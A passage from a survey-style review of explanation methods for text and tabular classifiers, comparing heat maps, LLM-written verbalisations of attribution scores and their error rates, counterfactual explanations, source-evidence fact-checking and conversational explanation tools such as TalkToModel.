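Fixed units such as sentences or symptoms may not suit every question. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users divide the text themselves. They can start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then select any phrase to make it a separate unit. The tool removes different combinations of units, asks the model for ten responses to each version, and estimates each unit's Shapley value from the share of responses that contain a given answer. It shows the results as a heat map.

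In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, and the customer doesn't want raw meat. The model correctly advises against the restaurant. Sentence-level scores highlight the right two sentences, but they don't show whether the model took into account that tartare is the only dish. The user therefore scores phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately, and these also get high scores.

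The tool's faithfulness score rises from 0.77 to 0.96 with the new units. The tool calculates this score by removing or adding units, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracking how quickly the model's output changes for a given percentage of words. Precise phrases have an advantage on this measure because removing them doesn't also remove irrelevant words. A further problem, which Boyle and colleagues acknowledge, is that the explanation and the test of its faithfulness both depend on removing text.

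They evaluated the tool in two stages. In the first, ten people created explanations for five kinds of task, including review sentiment, errors in prompts, and questions that require combining several facts. Six had experience with machine learning and four did not. On a seven-point scale, the experienced users rated ease of use 5.0 on average, and the novices rated it 3.0. Both groups found the tool helpful for understanding the model, with averages of 5.8 and 6.3.

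In the second stage, four people who worked with AI chose the most helpful of three explanations for the same output. One explanation came from a first-stage participant, one from the multi-level method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and one from SHAP's default method for text. The raters chose the participant's version 64% of the time, the multi-level method's 28% and SHAP's 8%, which fits 25, 11 and 3 votes. Participants' versions got their highest share, 75%, on questions that combine several facts.

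With so few raters, the result is only a first indication that people like units made by other people. A user who expects a certain phrase to matter will probably isolate it and leave the rest in large blocks, so the finished map may appeal to raters because it follows human reasoning, even if the model's was different. Neither stage tested whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model's behavior better.

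### Lost detail, arbitrary boundaries and wrong labels

A single score for a larger unit hides how its parts affected the output. A sentence-level map of the waiter review has only one unit, so it would look the same whether the classifier relied on "rude" or on "waiter". Relying on "waiter" would be a fault in the classifier, and a word-level map could expose it. Opposing effects can also cancel out. In "The food was superb but the waiter was rude", the two halves might score −1.2 and 1.2 for the class "negative review". The whole sentence would score about zero, although both halves strongly affected the output. Scores averaged by symptom can cancel in the same way.

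The result also depends on how the features are grouped. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest comparing several groupings of the same input. If a designer shows only one grouping, readers can't see that the designer chose it over others.

Research on images suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to this choice. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) scored shapes, such as circles and elongated regions, instead of pixels or square patches. The 43 participants in their study chose the shape-based explanation as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, in 15.2%. But when they had to identify an object from only the highlighted parts of the image, they were right 89.7% of the time with shapes and 91.7% with Grad-CAM.

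Concepts add another source of error because software has to assign text to them. Fong and colleagues compared their automatic division of 50 transcripts with one made by two human raters. At the best setting, precision was 0.87 and recall 0.88, so some passages were placed under the wrong symptom or under none. The paper's illustration of the matching step puts a question about hearing voices under the second domain, which is suspiciousness in its list of questions. This may be an error in the table, but the same mistake in the software would produce a bar labelled "suspiciousness" for evidence of hallucinations, even if the SHAP scores were faithful.

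The narratives can also introduce errors. An automatic check found that 6.76% of their statements contradicted the source text. A word heat map avoids both kinds of error because it shows the words the classifier read without naming or paraphrasing them.

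## Attributions put into sentences

Verbalisation turns attribution scores into sentences, so the reader doesn't have to interpret colours or bars. The designer must choose which parts of the input to mention and how to describe their influence.

*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) reports the first systematic comparison of written explanations with word heat maps. Participants rated text written by a language model highest, although it sometimes misreported the attribution scores. Later studies with newer models have also found that people like generated text, and other researchers have begun to measure how often it is wrong.

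### Which words to mention

A sentence about every score would be longer than the text it explains, so most scores have to be left out. Feldhus and colleagues measure what remains with coverage, the share of the total attribution that the mentioned words carry:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i|}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i*, *n* is the number of words in the text, and *M* is the set of words the explanation mentions. In the waiter example, naming "horribly" and "rude" covers 1.20 of 1.52, or 79%.

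Coverage depends only on which words appear in the explanation. The false statement "The classifier ignored 'horribly' and 'rude'" also has a coverage of 79%. The narratives generated by *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, mentioned factors that carried 94% of the total SHAP attribution. The narratives therefore left out little of importance, but a separate check is needed to tell whether they described each factor correctly.

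Picking the highest-scoring words gives the best coverage for a given number of words, but in a long review those words may be far apart and make little sense together. Feldhus and colleagues therefore also search for phrases. Span search finds runs of neighbouring words with a high average score, and convolution search also allows small gaps between the words. In the waiter sentence, the best three-word run is "was horribly rude", which averages 0.41 and covers 81% of the total. The three highest-scoring words are less readable but cover 92%. The final method pools the results of both searches with the top single words, joins neighbours into longer phrases, and keeps the candidates with the highest coverage.

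Some important features may be hard to understand even in a well-written sentence. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, addressed this problem before training the model. They asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers' medical measurements. They then trained one version of each model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable features from a longer list of informative ones.

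Participants then read template explanations of both versions. Their separate ratings of the explanations showed no statistically significant difference, but when they saw the explanations side by side, they chose the one with more understandable features more often than chance. This approach suits tables, where a designer can choose the columns, but a text classifier's features are whatever words the author wrote.

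### How to describe their influence

The simplest method is to insert the selected words into a fixed template. One of Feldhus and colleagues' templates turns the waiter example into this sentence:

> The words "horribly" and "rude" are most important for this prediction.

The template can't include a word that isn't in the review. However, its sentence omits the size and direction of the scores, which a heat map shows with colour. Rossberg and colleagues' template includes direction. It states the prediction, lists the supporting features in order of importance, and adds any opposing features as a caveat. For "The food was superb but the waiter was rude", such a template might produce "The classifier labelled the review negative because of 'rude', although 'superb' counted against this."

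A language model can write more varied text. Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the classifier's predicted label and the original text with a rounded score after each word, as in "horribly (0.60) rude (0.60)". They asked it for a brief explanation of the prediction. GPT-3.5 had more often matched a score to the wrong word in earlier attempts, when they supplied the words and scores as separate lists.

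*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate the scores in prose, from narratives, which connect the features to the decision through cause and effect. For example, "'Horribly' and 'rude' had the highest scores" is a description, while "The classifier recognised that the staff had treated the guest badly" is a narrative. The narrative goes beyond the evidence, because the scores show that two words influenced the output but not that the classifier represents anything about how staff treat guests.

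### Heat maps, templates and GPT-3.5 compared

Feldhus and colleagues tested the formats on 80 film reviews that one classifier had labelled positive or negative and 120 news articles that another had sorted into four topics. Both classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model, and the attribution scores came from integrated gradients. For the film reviews, they also tested extracted rationales, which are words that a separately trained model selects from the text.

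The ten participants had studied computational linguistics but had little or no experience with explanation methods. For each item, they read the text with one explanation and guessed the classifier's label. They then rated how helpful and how easy to understand the explanation was, each from 1 to 7. The researchers removed the predicted label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's text so that it wouldn't reveal the answer.

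| Measure | Heat map | Extracted rationale | Template | GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct guesses | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Film reviews: ease | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: correct guesses | 79.8% | not tested | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News: helpfulness | 5.26 | not tested | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| News: ease | 5.02 | not tested | 4.90 | 5.77 |

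GPT-3.5's explanations did best on every measure for film reviews. For news, they had the best ratings but the lowest accuracy, although a gap of two percentage points with ten participants is too small to rank the formats. Participants found templates less helpful than heat maps for both kinds of text, and easier only for film reviews. Because participants always saw an explanation, the results don't show how well they would have guessed without one.

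The researchers deliberately included 20 reviews (out of 80) and 56 articles (out of 120) that the classifiers had labelled wrongly. On the mislabelled reviews, participants guessed the classifier's label correctly 84.7% of the time with GPT-3.5's text, 74.5% with heat maps, 63.9% with templates and 58.4% with extracted rationales. If every review received the same number of guesses, accuracy on the correctly labelled reviews was between 95% and 97% with all four formats, so almost all of the advantage of GPT-3.5's text on film reviews comes from the 20 mislabelled ones.

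A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 had the predicted label, and its text questioned that label in 11 of the 20 mislabelled reviews. Because there are only two labels, a reader who sees the prediction questioned for a positive review can infer that the classifier said "negative". The same hint is less useful for news because three other topics remain, and GPT-3.5's text questioned the prediction for only 13 of the 56 mislabelled articles. For those articles, its text produced 64.5% correct guesses, compared with 70.2% for heat maps. The text may therefore have led on film reviews more because it commented on the prediction than because it explained the scores more clearly.

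After the test, eight participants answered a questionnaire with a five-point scale. They rated the templates higher than GPT-3.5's text for being concise and quick to read (4.00 versus 2.38). In GPT-3.5's text, they valued the input summaries (4.75) and the associations or context (4.50) that the model had added more than the numerical scores (2.38).

### Where GPT-3.5 misreported the scores

Feldhus and colleagues use the term explainer-faithfulness for agreement between the text and the attribution scores, whether or not the scores are faithful to the model. The text GPT-3.5 wrote sometimes did not match the scores. When explaining why an article had been classified as business news, it described "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words. It also corrected typing errors and replaced "not reliable" with "unreliable", which is harmless to a reader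 but makes automatic checking harder. In one film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", which reversed the meaning.

The word "negative" caused another problem because it can describe either a review's sentiment or the sign of a score. GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly for all the news articles but for only 72.5% of the film reviews. One explanation attributed a prediction of "negative sentiment" to high negative scores. A language model that confuses the two would report that "rude" counted against the label "negative review".

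GPT-3.5 also mentioned fewer of the highest-scoring words than the templates did. It tended to omit function words such as articles and prepositions, which people don't expect to matter. If a classifier relies on "to", an explanation that leaves the word out will hide that fault.

The researchers also trained a second language model, T5-large, to predict BERT's label from the explanation alone. For film reviews, it was right 94.3% of the time when the explanations came from templates and 81.3% when GPT-3.5 wrote them. For news, the figures were 91.9% and 69.2%. Feldhus and colleagues took this as confirmation that GPT-3.5's text was less faithful to the scores than the templates were.

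The comparison may not be fair, however. The results for GPT-3.5 correspond to 65 of 80 reviews and 83 of 120 articles. The human study also used 80 reviews and 120 articles, and BERT's mistakes were unusually common in them. The results for templates don't correspond to whole numbers of texts in those sets, so they probably come from a larger and easier collection. The errors the researchers found by reading the explanations are better evidence.

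### Stories and captions from newer models

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents XAIstories, a method in which a language model writes a short narrative about a prediction. One version, SHAPstories, bases the narrative on SHAP values, which are attribution scores. More than 90% of the general audience surveyed found these narratives convincing. Among data scientists, 83% said they were likely to use them to explain predictions to a general audience.

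Neither result measures understanding, because people can find a story convincing even if it reverses a feature's effect, especially when the false version is closer to what they expect.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) measured perceived understanding more directly. They asked 128 people to judge seven explanation displays, including a word heat map, bar charts and a heat map of a circuit board. Each person saw all seven displays with text by GPT-5.6 Sol and all seven without it, and the order of the two conditions was random. After each display, participants rated their agreement with two statements, that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

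The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Results were similar among the 75 people who passed all the attention checks. In an earlier study with 63 other participants and text written by GPT-4o, the gains were 0.43 and 0.30.

GPT-5.6 Sol received an image of each display, along with background information about the model and the task. It did not receive the raw attribution scores, so it had to infer them from colours, positions and any printed numbers. The researchers informally compared its text with experts' explanations while developing the prompt.

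The prompt also required practical benefits and any known improvements in accuracy, so the text did more than describe the display. For the circuit board, it stated that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That information could increase a reader's trust without helping them understand the map.

Higher perceived understanding was associated with 0.24 points of the gain in trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that either real understanding or an illusion of understanding could produce this pattern. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, which was not a statistically significant difference, although the published example is about 200 words long. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have helped them work out the display faster.

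The word heat map benefited least from text. It showed which words in a biography had led a model to predict the person's job. Text raised perceived understanding of it by 0.19 points, but the 0.14-point gain in trust was not significant. Participants already rated this display highest for understanding, which left less room for improvement. The gains did not differ significantly between the seven displays, so the study doesn't establish that text helps less with word heat maps than with other formats.

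### Explanations that don't use the scores

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, participants compared written explanations of fake reviews with highlighted words, but the two came from different AI systems. ChatGPT 5.0 classified each review and explained its own answer. The highlights were produced from a different classifier using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards through its layers to divide that output among the inputs.

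*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* based the content of its text explanations on interviews with ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees mentioned cues such as contradictions, excessive detail and repeated recommendations, and the researchers prompted ChatGPT to explain its classification with cues of this kind. They then prompted it to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". In one example, ChatGPT pointed out that the reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son.

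The 166 participants compared the two formats for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to 2 (text much better), text scored 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for decision support, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for requiring less mental effort.

The first four ratings were so strongly correlated that they probably reflect one general preference. The significance tests treated the 996 comparisons as independent, although each person contributed six. A preference this large would probably survive a stricter test, but the study did not test what participants understood about either classifier, so it shows only what they preferred. Several participants suggested combining short text with selected highlights.

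Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested whether attribution scores improve generated explanations. Three language models wrote 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, some with SHAP or LIME scores and some without. Two language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings, leaving out one forecasting model that the researchers tested only without scores.

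| Scores supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was significant. The accuracy criterion was supposed to measure agreement with the attribution scores, yet explanations written without the scores averaged 4.49. A fluent account of why electricity use rises in winter evidently satisfies these judges whether or not it describes the forecasting model. Human readers might be more critical, but they usually have no way to tell which explanations were based on the scores.

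A model's own explanation of its output may not match its attribution scores. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models' statements about how features affected their financial classifications with SHAP values for the same models. For Gemma-2-9B, the two agreed on average 50.0% of the time, or 57.2% when the model also had to give reasons. If a feature can only raise or lower the output, guessing would give about 50% agreement. The researchers suggest that the models relied on what the feature names implied. SHAP values can be wrong too, but with agreement this low, a model's own explanation can't replace a verbalisation of its scores.

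### How software checks the text

When the text does derive from scores, software can compare the two. For a word heat map, Feldhus and colleagues checked whether the words an explanation mentioned appeared in the input, and how many were among the highest-scoring. Such exact matching can detect "bad premise" if the review doesn't contain that phrase elsewhere, but it can't establish whether the explanation describes a word's influence correctly.

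*How good is my story?* (2024) introduced a more complete method for tabular data. One language model writes a narrative from a table of SHAP values. Another extracts the narrative's claims about each feature, and software compares them with the table.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used this method to check three kinds of claim: a feature's rank in importance, the sign of its influence, and its value in the input, such as the number of exams a student has failed. For each kind, accuracy is

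$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

where *M* is the number of narratives, *n* is the number of features in each, and *c* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a text about the waiter review states that "rude" and "horribly" supported the negative label but "waiter" counted against it. The first two signs are correct and the third is wrong, because "waiter" has a score of 0.20 for that label. Sign accuracy is therefore two out of three, or 67%.

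A missing value counts as correct, so a narrative that mentions "many" failed exams without giving the number is not marked down. Vague text therefore makes value accuracy look better.

### Error rates before and after revision

He and Martens tested 100 predictions from five datasets, on exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote four sets of narratives, and each narrative had to cover the four most important features. The researchers kept the worst set to leave room for improvement.

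In that set, 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error. Of the 400 claims of each kind, 40 about rank, 17 about sign and 4 about value were wrong. Swapping two features counts as two rank errors. Even a low error rate per claim can affect many narratives. If sign errors were independent, a rate of 17 in 400 would put at least one wrong sign in about 16% of narratives with four features.

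The researchers then used five language models to revise the narratives. In each test, the same model checked the text and rewrote it. The simplest procedure told the model only which features had errors and what kind they were. A second procedure added instructions for correcting them, and a third also included advice on making the text more coherent. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still contained reported errors after two revisions.

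| Model | Errors identified | Corrections added | Corrections and style advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with 30 faulty narratives by its own count and reduced them to 3 without detailed instructions. Three of the other models needed the corrections. Every model's narratives still had many more errors when it received advice on style, partly because the advice encouraged the models to group related features, which changed the order of importance.

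He and Martens also let the models write their own first drafts and revise them twice with corrections from a fixed rule. Of the 1,200 claims checked per model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp then got 99.9% right (about 1 error), Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.7% (about 16) and GPT-5 98.4% (about 19). The researchers inspected DeepSeek's one remaining error and found that the checker had misread a correct narrative.

Such misreadings were common. If a narrative calls one effect "slight" and another "minor", the checker has to guess which feature ranks higher. Replacing the single checker with a majority vote of five models reduced the faulty narratives in Claude's best result from 3 to 1. But the majority can also be wrong. The vote often made results slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was better at extracting claims than the others.

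These misreadings inflate the reported error counts. The researchers did not look for faulty narratives that the checker had passed, because an earlier validation had found none. That validation used a different checker, based on GPT-4o, so the true number of errors could be higher or lower than the table shows. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may make fewer mistakes.

### Errors that make the story more plausible

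Some of the errors match what most people would expect to be true. In one of He and Martens's examples, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing an exam, but the language model described it as a disadvantage.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit scoring. A model rated a borrower as high-risk, although the borrower's age (−0.0092), income (−0.0569) and plan to use the loan for a business venture (−0.0720) had all lowered the predicted risk. The generated text presented all three as reasons for the high risk, so three of its four checkable claims had the wrong sign. It also recommended closely monitoring the borrower's credit history. This single case gives no error rate, but the text reads well and states the overall risk correctly, so a reader without the scores would have little reason to doubt it.

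In both examples, the false version is a tidier story. This may also be true of the film review in which "good premise" became "bad premise", if the classifier had labelled that review negative. When a language model replaces an unexpected feature effect with a familiar one, it removes the evidence that a developer or loan officer needs. A template that reports signs directly from the scores would avoid this error, though readers may find it repetitive.

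The checks also don't cover reasons that a language model adds. In a narrative about a football award, the model wrote that 22 fouls had reduced a team's chances and probably reflected a lack of discipline. The SHAP values can support the first claim but contain nothing about discipline. *How good is my story?* explored whether perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, could identify implausible additions. When He and Martens tried it, they found almost no difference between original and revised narratives. Even a more sensitive version would give better scores to familiar reasons, so it might not have flagged the false claim about family support.

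## Counterfactuals, source evidence and dialogue in place of attributions

An attribution score indicates that a word mattered to the output, but not what would have changed the output or whether the output is true. Presenting the scores as colours, bars or generated sentences doesn't add that information. Some explanations therefore use counterfactuals, source evidence or dialogue instead, though each leaves out something that a heat map shows.

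### What would have changed the label

In the waiter example, the classifier's probability of a negative review is about 82%, and "rude" accounts for 0.60 of the total score of 1.52. Deleting "rude" would not change the label, though a reader of the heat map might expect it to. "Horribly" contributes 0.40 on its own and the other five words contribute 0.32, which still gives a probability of 67%. Deleting "horribly" as well lowers it only to 58%. No deletion can make this review positive, because the classifier starts from even odds and every word counts towards "negative".

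A counterfactual explanation presents a change that does alter the label. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) cites a definition from 2017: the smallest change to the input's features that changes the prediction to a chosen output. As a formula,

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where *x* is the original input, *x′* a changed version, *d* the distance between them, *f* the model and *y′* the chosen output. For text, the simplest distance is the number of replaced words. Suppose that software tries these versions on the invented classifier:

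| Version | Words replaced | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The waiter was never rude to us | 1 | Negative |
| The waiter was horribly kind to us | 1 | Positive |
| The waiter was wonderfully kind to us | 2 | Positive |

"The waiter was horribly kind to us" is the counterfactual, because a single replacement changes the label. Few people would write that sentence, so software that also selects for natural wording might choose "wonderfully kind". The version with "never" keeps the negative label and so isn't a counterfactual, but it shows that the classifier doesn't account for the negation. A heat map of the original review couldn't show this, because the review doesn't contain "never".

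*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes counterfactuals as answers to a contrastive question, such as why a review is negative rather than positive. It traces their first use in explaining classifiers to document classification. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) compared five methods for generating counterfactuals, using three automatic metrics.

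A counterfactual doesn't show how important each word was. A reader who sees "kind" in place of "rude" doesn't learn that "horribly" had the same score as "rude", or that "waiter" also counted towards the negative label. The reader also sees only the replacement that the software selected, though many others might work equally well.

The smallest change may not be the most useful one, especially if the explanation is meant as advice. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a designer's idea of how much effort a change requires may differ from the user's. Their model of how people choose between counterfactuals predicted the preferred one with 84% accuracy. Sometimes no useful change exists. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a study in which 17 people read explanations of a smart home's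 behaviour in six scenes. In scenes where nobody could change the relevant conditions, the counterfactual conveyed the same information as a statement of the cause.

### Counterfactuals compared with causes and importance scores

Counterfactuals can help people predict a system's decisions, but they don't necessarily help more than other explanations. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system after seeing counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or descriptions that explained nothing. Predictions were more accurate with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but not more accurate than with causal explanations. Participants nevertheless found counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more.

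A comparison with importance scores comes from Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They asked 200 people in Britain about models that predict the risk of chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Each person saw four formats in random order:

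- **Feature importance** was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall.
- **The decision surface** was a two-dimensional map of how the prediction for one person would change with two of the measurements.
- **The counterfactual** was a sentence naming new values, such as a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30, that would have led to a prediction of low risk.
- **The model architecture** was the full equation with its coefficients, or the full tree.

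For each format, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement concerned information in the explanation. The other sounded relevant but could not be judged from the explanation, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed that the model relied on BMI and insulin, but not whether higher values would raise a person's predicted risk.

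| Format | Correct about what it shows | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly, while the other three figures in the last column are estimates from their regression coefficients. Participants understood the decision surface and the bar chart best and rated them easiest to understand, but seldom recognised what these formats left out. Those who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-interpret explanations that are easy to understand.

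The evidence for that general rule is weaker than it appears from the table. People did significantly better on missing information with counterfactuals than with each of the other formats, but the regression showed no significant difference between the model architecture, which people found hard to understand, and the two easy formats. People who answered more questions correctly about what the explanations showed were no worse at recognising what they left out. Each format also had its own statements, and some statements may have been harder than others.

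Participants were also reluctant to choose "cannot infer". On average, they chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. This reluctance could explain the low scores in the last column, but not why counterfactuals scored higher than the rest.

With counterfactuals, many participants assumed that the two measurements in the sentence were the most important ones, which need not be true. A reader of the waiter example could likewise conclude from "horribly kind" that "rude" mattered more than "horribly". Xuan and colleagues didn't test word heat maps, but a reader who expects the label to change when "rude" is removed is over-interpreting the heat map in a similar way.

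### Showing the evidence without the verdict

People who use an AI's answer often care less about how the model produced it than about whether it is true. Source evidence addresses that second question directly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested source evidence with people who checked single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. A typical sentence was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

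One AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It repeats this process up to 50 times, takes the majority verdict, and uses the size of the majority as its confidence. On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, and people working alone did better. Jain and colleagues divided their participants into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how the main forms of assistance changed accuracy compared with no assistance.

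| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Higher (79.3% against 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Quotations and reasoning | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
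| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Higher (86%) | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Higher (84%) | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Quotations with reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right. However, people who saw them had an overall accuracy of 69.8%, which implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without assistance. Overall accuracy without assistance was 67.3%, and only search results with quotations raised it significantly, to 73.3%.

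The two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", produced the lowest overall accuracy, at 64.9%. They contained twice as much text as the next longest format, so participants may have stopped reading. Search results without selected quotations made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from selecting the relevant passages.

A likely reason quotations succeeded is that they can be useful even if the verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues classified the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict alone, so an AI that found the correct passage but misjudged it counted as wrong. A reader who saw only the passage could still reach the right answer.

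The advantage of showing quotations is not firmly established. With nine comparisons against the unassisted group, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006, and neither the overall gain (p = 0.023) nor the gain when the AI was right (p = 0.009) would meet it. In a later round with more practised participants, quotations had no significant benefit (p = 0.647), and the complete output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help (p = 0.004). The evidence against showing the complete output is therefore stronger than the evidence for showing quotations.

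Quotations did help as part of a larger procedure. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high, and otherwise used the majority answer of people who saw quotations. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% when the people had no assistance.

Source evidence supports or contradicts a claim, but it doesn't explain the model that made it. The fact-checker searched the web after Gemini had written the sentence, so its quotations can't have influenced what Gemini wrote. A passage about fertilisers can confirm the sentence about algae even if Gemini wrote that sentence for a bad reason. Such evidence therefore can't show a developer whether a sentiment classifier relies on "waiter". It also works only for claims that outside sources can settle, and no website can confirm that the waiter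 review is negative.

### Asking the model questions

A dialogue system lets the designer offer several kinds of explanation. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and the system runs whichever tool can answer it. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built an early example, TalkToModel, for models that work on tables of data, and describe it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*.

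In the paper's example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their BMI were ten points higher. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into commands, which here select the patients over 30, raise their BMI by 10 and request predictions.
2. The software runs the commands on the diabetes model.
3. It inserts the results into a prewritten template. The model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% of them with the higher BMI.

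The user then asks how important BMI is "on the over thirty group". TalkToModel runs an attribution method and reports that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features. To choose the method, the software tries SHAP and several versions of LIME, alters the values of the features that each ranks highest, and selects the one whose top features change the prediction most. Other commands produce counterfactuals or find groups of patients for whom the model is often wrong.

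The weak point is translating users' questions into commands. The best language model produced exactly the right commands for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about repeat offending and 63.5% about credit. When the translation is wrong, the system can correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that offered similar functions. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people trained in machine learning each answered five questions with one system and five with the other. The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those answers right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds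 with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

However, the questions asked for facts that either system could display, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for individual predictions. To answer these, they had to find the right tab and select the right patient. Slack and colleagues therefore showed that conversation makes such facts easier to find, but not that it improves decisions.

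Newer systems use general language models that can call tools directly. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced TalkToModel's dialogue software with a model of this kind and left the explanation tools unchanged. In a 30-person study, participants completed tasks more accurately and in fewer conversational turns with the new version.

The new version writes its own replies instead of filling in templates, which could introduce errors. In two tests, the tool's output fully supported 93.6% and 91.5% of the replies. Nguyen and colleagues stress that these figures measure agreement with the tool's output, not faithfulness to the model.

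*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a chat system whose language model chooses which tools to run but never receives their results, so it can't misreport them. The software displays the results through templates. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both this system and a dashboard to examine a model that predicts heart disease. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat system. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that was most important across all patients.

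The chat system confused one participant in a different way. When asked to describe the model, they described the language model that ran the conversation instead of the one that predicted heart disease. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people but excluded half for not completing the task properly, so these results are only examples of what can go wrong.

### Conversation, learning and over-reliance

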